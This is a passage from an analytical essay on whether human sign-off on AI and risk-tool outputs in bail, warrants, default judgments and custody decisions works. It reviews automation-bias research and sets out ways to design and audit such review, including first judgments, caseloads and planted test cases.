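Neither side's figures show how many warrants the judges should have refused. No one has established how long a proper review takes, and the researchers could not obtain the refused applications for comparison. Judges also approved warrants quickly before the software existed. In 1985, researchers who observed 84 warrant proceedings found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

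In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) rechecked for mistakes 188 Los Angeles debt-collection cases that creditors had won by default. In 4% of them, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old to sue for. In 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% the creditor should first have corrected an error. Among 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds the team checked, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

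The court's lawyers have about four minutes for each case, while the team's research assistants took 14. A file averages 55 pages, so the lawyers have just over four seconds a page, close to the pace the Australian minister in Carrascalao would have needed. Losing a debt case is very different from losing one's liberty, but in both default judgments and warrant applications the signer hears from only one side, and nobody is there to point out what the file lacks.

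Bail decisions can also be less individualized than they look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied on very few. In one experiment, a two-factor rule best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of participants, and records from two British courts showed a similar pattern. Researchers who find that signers give decisions little attention when using AI therefore still have to show that they would have given them more without it.

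### Experiments with language models

Worledge and her colleagues also built a tool to help with default judgments. It uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check a case against seven legal requirements. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quotes passages that the reviewer can open in the original file. The team gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

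Students with the tool judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took about a quarter less time. The tool helped most when a reviewer had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. Among 18 reviews of cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, students with the tool caught the problem in 17, while those without it caught 11. But both groups missed half of the six cases in which the creditor had not properly shown that it owned the debt.

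When the tool was wrong, students who saw its recommendation tended to do worse than students who reviewed the same requirement without it. Those who saw the recommendations still caught most of the tool's mistakes, and the benefit from correct recommendations outweighed the harm from wrong ones.

This is the most encouraging result for a signer who uses AI, but the conditions were favorable. The students had a checklist and more than twice the time court staff have, and they could verify each recommendation by reading a quoted passage. A custody officer cannot verify a risk score this way, because nothing in the file shows that the man will offend on Sunday.

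An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues describe, gives less support to AI summaries. Highlighting the important passages in a legal complaint cut the time students needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Students given only a summary were neither faster nor better. Highlights take readers to the original words, but a careful reader of a summary still has to find those words to check it.

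Today's best models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and would probably make fewer mistakes in the Los Angeles cases, but rare mistakes may be harder to watch for. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of ways to oversee AI, which found it difficult to help people judge answers from a system they knew was right most of the time. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's paper on an experiment with recruiters, found that those with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of that effect. This is no reason for a police force to buy a worse tool, but officers may not check a better one as carefully.

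### Earlier experiments on automation bias

Before language models, most experiments used numerical forecasts. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict what defendants would do if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's forecast predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the forecast itself. Seeing the forecast led participants to wrongly rate fewer defendants as risky, among both black and white defendants, but its effect on their predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. In another experiment from the same year, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's advice.

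These results look more like too little reliance than too much. Older research from other fields suggests the opposite. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers, many about aviation and healthcare, which found automation bias to be fairly robust across fields. They also describe three Dutch studies from 2020 and 2021, with 2,854 participants in total, that did not find it. Participants deciding whether a school should renew teachers' contracts were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

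In the third Dutch study, the civil servants who took part were less willing to follow the algorithm. The researchers linked this to a childcare benefits scandal in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that took account of nationality. Pilots and doctors had worked for years with machines that were usually right, but these officials had just read about an algorithm that had done great harm. Automation bias is therefore unlikely to be a fixed human trait.

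The second Dutch study found a different bias, which the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to rely on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name than when the teacher had a Dutch name. This bias is a particular danger in detention decisions, because an officer could reject the tool's output often enough to look independent while accepting it mainly when it confirms a prejudice.

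### Judges with real cases

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen group of cases, the judge at a person's first hearing received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation. The judge could release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The researchers also calculated what the tool would have recommended in the cases where the judge never saw it.

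| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation changed relatively few decisions and did not make them more accurate. The researchers counted a decision as an error if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided another arrest if released on a signature, or if the judge released someone on a signature who then missed court or was arrested again. They could not observe what everyone given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. But random assignment had made the two groups alike, so the researchers could still estimate the difference between the groups' error rates, and they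 found no significant difference.

If judges had followed the tool every time, they would have made more errors about missed hearings and violent offences, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though models from 2024 are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

A study may find no overall effect because opposite changes cancel out. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found only suggestive evidence, from preliminary data, that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

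Virginia has used a risk score since 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no improvement in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment. The score did affect individual cases, however. In a 2019 talk on the research, Doleac reported that scoring just above the "low-risk" cut-off made prison 6 to 7 percentage points more likely.

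The Virginia judges' departures were related to age, marital status and employment, which were associated with more lenient sentences, and to race, with black offenders receiving longer ones. Some of this may reflect legitimate aims that the score ignores. For example, a judge may think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. The racial difference is much harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, simulations suggest that always following the score would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending, which was roughly the trade-off the legislature had wanted.

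Judges in Kentucky could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when the state began, in June 2011, to recommend that they not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It didn't change how risk was calculated, so the effect of the recommendation can be separated from that of the forecast. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared decisions just below and just above the high-risk line, before and after the change. In cases near that line, the recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to decide against money bail.

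The same policy also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that the risk level had influenced about 80% of cases before the policy, and she reduced her estimate of the recommendation's effect to allow for the rest. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from a forecast, but lenient decisions in their cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

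### Judges who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges improve on an algorithm when they disagree with it. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges had used a risk tool for more than a decade. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

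The researchers compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same proportion of defendants, because otherwise the comparison would mostly show which one released more people. The judge was better at choosing whom to release if the defendants the judge released missed court or were arrested again less often than those the algorithm would have released. Judges received cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how defendants whom one judge had detained would have behaved if released.

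Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overall, their choices raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, so a person can improve on it.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which poorly predicted a defendant's behaviour. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in unrelated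 cases.

These judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report, without speaking to the defendant. The hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, so the judges had few chances to learn the kind of individual fact that might justify a departure. The study shows that most of these judges misused the extra information they had, but it cannot show how well they would have decided after a proper conversation with the defendant.

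This study and the one in Dane County appear to disagree about whether a judge or an algorithm does better because they measured different things. In Dane County, the researchers tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judge's decisions, so the comparison penalised the tool for recommending bail too often. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still have its cut-off for detention in the wrong place, so an authority that knows only that its tool is "more accurate than judges" does not know whether to follow the tool's recommendations.

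### Why the results differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from all this research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. Judges often disagree with the tools, which shows that they do not follow them blindly in every case, but they may still rely on them too heavily in some, as the students in Los Angeles did. The research is also mostly about American judges, who have more independence and status than many officials who use such tools.

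Information from outside the system explains some of the variation. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the decisions of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who choose which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's tool to show some of them the wrong risk scores. The researchers found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the details of the call and other records, and could notice when a score did not fit.

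Expertise helps only if it lets the signer recognise which details matter. The better bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had no more years on the bench than the weaker ones. Most bail judges get poor feedback, because they may never learn what happened to the people they released and cannot learn what those they detained would have done. The Los Angeles students were beginners but could check their answers against a document.

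Blame probably has a strong influence as well. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less risky for the judge, who can share responsibility with whoever designed it. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation to release was following policy, while the newspapers could single out a judge who ignored a recommendation to detain. Her results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since judges may also have taken the new recommendation as a statement of what Kentucky wanted. The fall in releases after ICE altered its tool does not settle the question either, because the agency changed the forecasts along with the recommendations.

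McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) develop a mathematical model of this problem. In it, a recommendation gives the decision-maker information but also sets a default, which they have a reason to follow even when they disagree with it. A doctor might privately think a patient safe to discharge but follow a "high risk" warning because of the consequences of overriding it and being wrong. Training that doctor to understand the score better would not help much, because the doctor already disagrees with it. The hospital would have to change how it treats staff who depart from the tool for a good reason but get a bad outcome.

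Workload also matters. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research suggesting that people rely on machines more when they have several tasks at once, or when one task is complicated to check. But people with too little to do may also stop paying attention. An officer with 12 people waiting and an officer who has approved a simple recommendation every ten minutes all night could make the same mistake, the first from overload and the second from inattention.

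### What an override rate can show

Police using Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk that a violent partner will attack again, have reportedly kept its rating about 95% of the time. Staff at Polish job centres reportedly changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories that a program assigned to unemployed people, before Poland abandoned the system. Such figures alone do not prove that the human is a rubber stamp, though critics cite them as proof and may be right.

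In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched about 70% of the tool's recommendations when the judge had not seen them and 75.5% when the judge had, so seeing them raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points. An auditor who knew only the second figure might wrongly conclude that the tool was deciding most of the cases. The judge and the tool used many of the same facts and often reached the same result. With a more accurate tool and a larger share of easy cases, two independent assessments could agree far more often than they did in Dane County.

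A high override rate isn't good evidence of careful judgment either. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who made better decisions than the algorithm and judges who made worse ones overrode it about equally often, at similar risk levels and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Rewarding judges for overriding more would have encouraged both groups, and the weaker group was nine times as large. Overrides can also be unfair. In an earlier study of Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the tool and impose harsher conditions for black defendants than for similar white defendants, partly because judges in counties with more white residents had adopted the lenient recommendations more readily.

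The useful comparison is between how often staff depart from the system's output when it is wrong and when it is right. The fault in Allegheny County made this comparison possible, and staff there departed more often when the output was wrong. The Spanish and Polish figures do not separate the two kinds of case. The 95% acceptance rate for VioGén would be alarming if officers accepted obviously wrong ratings as often as correct ones, but much less so if nearly all the departures were in cases the system had got wrong.

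### Green's objection to oversight rules

In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on the experimental evidence, he argued that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do this job. If people cannot, the policies do harm, because a government can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the human who supposedly corrects it, and can blame that human when something goes wrong. He called this a "loophole" that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms without taking responsibility for them. He proposed requiring agencies to show that a tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works before they use it, and giving the public a say in the decision.

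Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) revive this critique in *Humanwashing*, comparing talk of a "human in the loop" to companies' use of green labels to improve the image of polluting products. They also cite an analysis of more than a hundred experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the person.

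That analysis supports Green less than it may seem to. It compares the combination of person and AI with whichever does better alone, so a person's large improvement with an excellent AI still counts as a loss if the AI alone would have done better. Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes, but this does not follow. In Green and Chen's own experiment, people using the algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone but better than people without it.

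For reserved decisions, the comparison with AI alone is mostly irrelevant, because a police force can choose only between a custody officer with the tool and one without it. The Los Angeles experiment gives some reason to use a tool that finds checkable facts in a long file. In the Dane County trial, the judge decided about as accurately without a risk score as with one, which gives a police force or court little reason to buy one.

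Another reply to Green is that people who sign off without AI also make mistakes that nobody notices. The Los Angeles court approved defective claims before it had any AI, and some Utah judges approved warrants faster than they could have read them. An imperfect human check on a useful tool may therefore be better than what came before. This is a good argument against banning such tools until oversight is perfect. But Green asks for evidence that the oversight works, and people's poor record makes that evidence more necessary.

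Lawyers can also answer that accuracy is only one of their reasons for requiring a signature, and that experiments on accuracy don't test the others, accountability and dignity. This argument is persuasive when the officer who signs talks to the detainee. It does little to justify sign-off by the bail judges who decided before the hearing, or by a reviewer who sees only a name and a score.

How far Green is right depends on what a legal rule does once a human is present. His criticism is strong against Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives an organisation a reason to describe a weak check as a strong one, although the Amsterdam appeal court did not simply accept Uber's account of its checks. The criticism is weaker against the English rules on fettering and delegation, because signing without real consideration breaches them. The EU's AI Act falls between the two. Its duties still apply when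 a human is present, but it relies partly on overseers staying alert to automation bias, and the research does not establish that telling them to do so will work.

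## Setting up and auditing a sign-off

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. To do this, a police force would first have to decide how its officers sign off, including when they see the tool's score and how long they have to review each file. It would then have to measure how many of the tool's mistakes they catch. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements in experiments, but others are supported only by advice from regulators and academics.

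### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

The custody officer could write "release" or "detain", and a brief reason, before seeing the score. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this order with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. On the third case, 66.2% of participants who made their judgement before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

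Most of that advantage disappeared when the first group saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily have been chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's mistake outright (25 of the 150 in total), while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A custody officer has no middle option, and the experiment doesn't show what those 67 would have decided without one.

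An authority should not hide the AI's output altogether. When the AI was right, seeing its output first helped. Of the group that did, 63.2% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. But authorities have a reason to be strict about the order in difficult cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and participants who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

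A first judgment is also useful to an auditor, even if it does little for the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's initial view matches the AI's advice, nobody can infer that the person relied on it. If the file contains only the tool's "detain" and the officer's "detain", an auditor cannot tell agreement from deference. With a first judgment, the auditor can count how often officers changed their minds and check whether the tool was right when they did. The software should lock and time-stamp the entry, because an officer in a hurry could otherwise type anything and correct it later.

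### Asking for reasons either way

Asking officers for reasons only when they disagree with the tool makes agreeing easier, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that human insight is harder to put into words than a score. In its example, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this because an algorithm has given the applicant a nine. Requiring reasons only from the interviewer makes this imbalance worse.

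There is little experimental evidence that giving reasons improves decisions. In the closest study, *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions led people to think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. The best argument for requiring reasons is that a court or auditor can check them against the file afterwards.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's guidance on auditing AI, recommends logging every override and the reasons for it. It also recommends recording the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. An authority should do both, because a log of overrides alone would contain nothing about the cases in which officers agreed with the AI.

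### Time and access to the evidence

If an authority gives each official 40 files in a seven-hour day, the official has 10.5 minutes per file, with no breaks. If writing the record takes three minutes, 7.5 minutes remain for reading and thinking. The research assistants who rechecked debt cases in Los Angeles needed 14 minutes for each. At that pace, an official could finish only 30 files in the day.

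The average can also mislead. Thirty simple files at six minutes each and ten difficult ones at 24 minutes would fill the same 420 minutes, so an official who gives every file 10.5 minutes is rushing the difficult ones, which matter most. The authority should time some files of each kind, allow for breaks and telephone calls, and set the caseload from the result. Regulators recommend manageable caseloads, but research on workload doesn't provide a correct number of minutes. Officials could easily evade a compulsory minimum by leaving the file open on the screen.

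Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. A university might allow that, but a custody officer cannot skip the easy cases, because section 38 requires a decision about each person.

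Signers also need to be able to open the evidence behind an output. Some experimental support comes from the students in Los Angeles who could click through from each recommendation to the original passage. An explanation written by the AI is a weaker substitute. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that dermatologists judging possible skin cancers did no better with an AI that explained its advice than with one that did not. However, the Dutch regulator warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, and data-protection law limits how much personal data an official may look through.

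### Protecting signers who depart

Fear of punishment helps explain why staff at Polish job centres changed so few of the program's categories. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. According to research that the Dutch regulator cites, a trainer also told them not to correct the categories "because the Ministry will check it". The obvious remedy is to record each decision to accept a category in the same way, so that changes do not stand out.

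In 2019, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an override should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure staff by throughput. Both are recommendations. The Kentucky bail study suggests that fear of blame affects decisions, but it did not test whether protecting people from blame improves their decisions.

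Protection should not cover every departure from the score. An officer who rejects low scores mainly when the suspect is black needs correcting, and a general promise of immunity would prevent that. A fairer rule is to judge officers on what they knew and wrote at the time. If an officer releases a man for good reasons and the man then misses court, the officer should not suffer for it. The same rule should apply to an officer who followed the score, since otherwise following it would remain the safer career choice.

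### Adding a second reviewer

Berger and colleagues compared two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who also has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the alternative by pairing people's existing answers from ten datasets, which together contained more than 41,000 human judgments. One dataset consisted of predictions about whether offenders would be arrested again. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

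Having an independent second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI does well because people often ignore good advice. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person chose the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, letting the first person decide worked better. People who had been right at first kept their answer 80% of the time, but a second person sided with them only 47% of the time. The AI in these data was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses, but a less accurate tool could reverse that result.

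Using a second person also takes a lot of staff time, since they had to step in for between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the data. For a reserved decision, letting them break the tie would be unlawful, because if the second officer could side with the tool and overrule the custody officer, the person named in section 38 would no longer be deciding. The second officer could lawfully give an independent opinion before the custody officer makes the final decision. Berger and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which might well produce a smaller gain.

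### What the signer adds

An auditor needs to know whether signers remove more errors than they introduce. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar in Germany, includes this in its most demanding standard, under which oversight should reduce the risks of human intervention as well as those of the AI.

Suppose a tool recommends "detain" or "release" in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 10% of them. Signers catch 30% of its errors and overturn 2% of its correct recommendations.

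| | Tool right (900 cases) | Tool wrong (100 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer follows the tool | 882 correct | 70 errors | 952 |
| Signer overrides the tool | 18 errors | 30 correct | 48 |

The override rate is 4.8%. Checking reduces the number of errors only from 100 to 88.

To generalise, let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that signers catch, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn:

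- Override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*
- Final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*
- Signers reduce errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*

When the tool is wrong 10% of the time, it produces nine correct outputs for every error. To have a positive net effect, signers must therefore catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil correct outputs. Here the ratio of those two rates is 15, but fairly small changes can make the net effect negative.

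| Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors per 1,000 without signers | Errors per 1,000 with signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 100 | 88 |
| 10% | 30% | 4% | 100 | 106 |
| 10% | 15% | 2% | 100 | 103 |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 50 | 54 |

The signers in the last row are as good as those in the first, but the tool is better. Once the tool's error rate falls below 6.25%, these signers reduce overall accuracy. A force cannot lawfully remove the custody officer, so it has to give officers something that helps them tell good outputs from bad.

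Telling these signers to be more suspicious would not be enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory to checking, measuring a person's ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs separately from their general willingness to intervene. Under the theory's standard assumptions, if these signers became more willing to intervene but no better at spotting errors, raising their catch rate from 30% to 50% would mean wrongly overturning about 6.3% of correct outputs, so they would catch 50 errors but create about 57 new ones.

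The override rate reveals none of this by itself. Forty-eight overrides could all be corrections, leaving 52 errors, or all be mistakes, leaving 148.

The totals also give every error the same weight. Suppose the tool had wrongly recommended release in all 30 cases where signers caught an error, and rightly recommended release in all 18 cases where they introduced one. The signers have reduced the number of errors, but 18 more people are detained without good grounds. An auditor should therefore count wrongful detentions and wrongful releases separately.

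The authority has to define an error before counting anything. One test is whether experienced reviewers, who see only what was available at the time, think the legal grounds existed. This is a better test than whether the person later offended, because even a lawful release can turn out badly.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

An auditor can estimate how often signers catch errors by planting cases with known answers, since in real cases nobody knows at first which outputs are wrong. If signers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about 13 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%.

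That range is too wide to show whether having signers reduces errors. If the other figures stay the same, signers who catch 17% of errors leave 101 per 1,000, slightly more than with no signer, while signers who catch 43% leave 75. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 320 planted errors.

The auditor must also plant correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that if a test scores only caught errors, someone who rejected everything would get full marks, and it recommends including true but surprising items. Even 50 such items are too few to measure a low rate of wrongful overturning. If signers overturned none of the 50, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, and at that rate the signers in the example would create far more errors than they caught.

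Invented errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the rate at which checkers miss a system's own errors by the rate at which they miss independently planted ones. If signers miss 84% of the tool's real errors and 70% of planted ones, the ratio is 1.2, which suggests that they share some of the tool's blind spots. Ghanem also advises keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly.

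### Planting errors when someone's liberty is at stake

The Dutch and British regulators both suggest "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading material to see whether they object. This is reasonable for a complaints department, but no gain in measurement justifies doing it with a real detainee's file. If an auditor put a false "high risk" label on the file and the officer believed it, the detainee could spend the weekend in a cell because of a test. The force would also have given its own officer false information about a decision that affects someone's liberty.

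Testing with fictional people is safer but can still cause harm. A judge who reviews an invented warrant application has less time for real ones, and someone must intercept the signed warrant before an officer acts on it. The method hardly works in a custody suite, because the officer would notice that there was no detainee. Secret tests may also make staff feel watched. The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can discourage people from openly questioning an algorithm, so staff should at least know that tests take place and what managers will do with the results.

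Using closed files avoids most of these problems. An auditor can remove the names and outcomes from old cases, change some of the AI outputs, and ask officers to decide the cases in a training session, where nobody's liberty depends on the answers. But the officers know it is an exercise and are probably more careful than they would be at three in the morning, so the results are better evidence of what they can do than of what they usually do.

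The auditor can also recheck real decisions after they have taken effect. In the example, reviewers could examine all 48 overrides and a random 200 of the 952 cases in which signers followed the tool. They should find about 15 errors among those 200. Allowing for chance, this would put the catch rate between roughly 22% and 46%, a margin similar to that from the 50 planted errors. The recheck would also measure ordinary work. At 14 minutes a file, the 248 files would take one reviewer a little over eight days. Reviewers should reach their own view before seeing the tool's output or the signer's decision. If they find that someone is still in detention without good grounds, they must report it immediately, even if this affects the audit.

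### Warning signs

Ghanem's claim that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing" is too strict for small numbers of cases. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that it makes no mistakes in ten cases. After 100 cases without an override, it is no longer plausible that the tool made no mistakes.

An auditor comparing override rates with error rates also needs to check that both cover the same ratings. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners, only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it rated high risk went on to reoffend. The first figure covers every rating and the second only the high ones, so together they don't show whether officials deferred too much to the tool. To judge that, an auditor would need to know how often officials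 departed from the high ratings and what "high" was supposed to mean.

The signs below justify opening files, but none of them proves that a particular decision was empty.

- Signers take about as long over thick files as thin ones, or sign before opening the documents they cite.
- The reasons stay the same when the facts differ, or appear only when the signer departs from the output.
- Departures mostly go in one direction, or mostly affect one ethnic group.
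- Signers depart less often late in a shift or when the queue is long.
- First judgments are missing, or signers entered them after the output appeared.
- Departing requires a supervisor's approval or extra screens, and agreeing does not.
- Signers cannot explain what the output measures or how often it is wrong.
- Complaints and appeals often succeed in cases where the signer agreed with the tool.

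One signer may be responsible for most of a bad result. The ICO recommends a process for reviewing decisions again if there is a "rogue" reviewer, and an authority that detains people should use that process quickly.

An auditor should also read the statute before calculating anything, because a sign-off can perform well and still be invalid. In England and Wales, for example, two psychiatrists' recommendations would be invalid if they assessed the patient only by video, because the law requires them to examine the patient in person. The recommendations would be invalid even if the psychiatrists recorded their views separately before seeing any score, took an hour over each case and caught 95% of planted errors. Those figures would be far better than those of most signers in the research.
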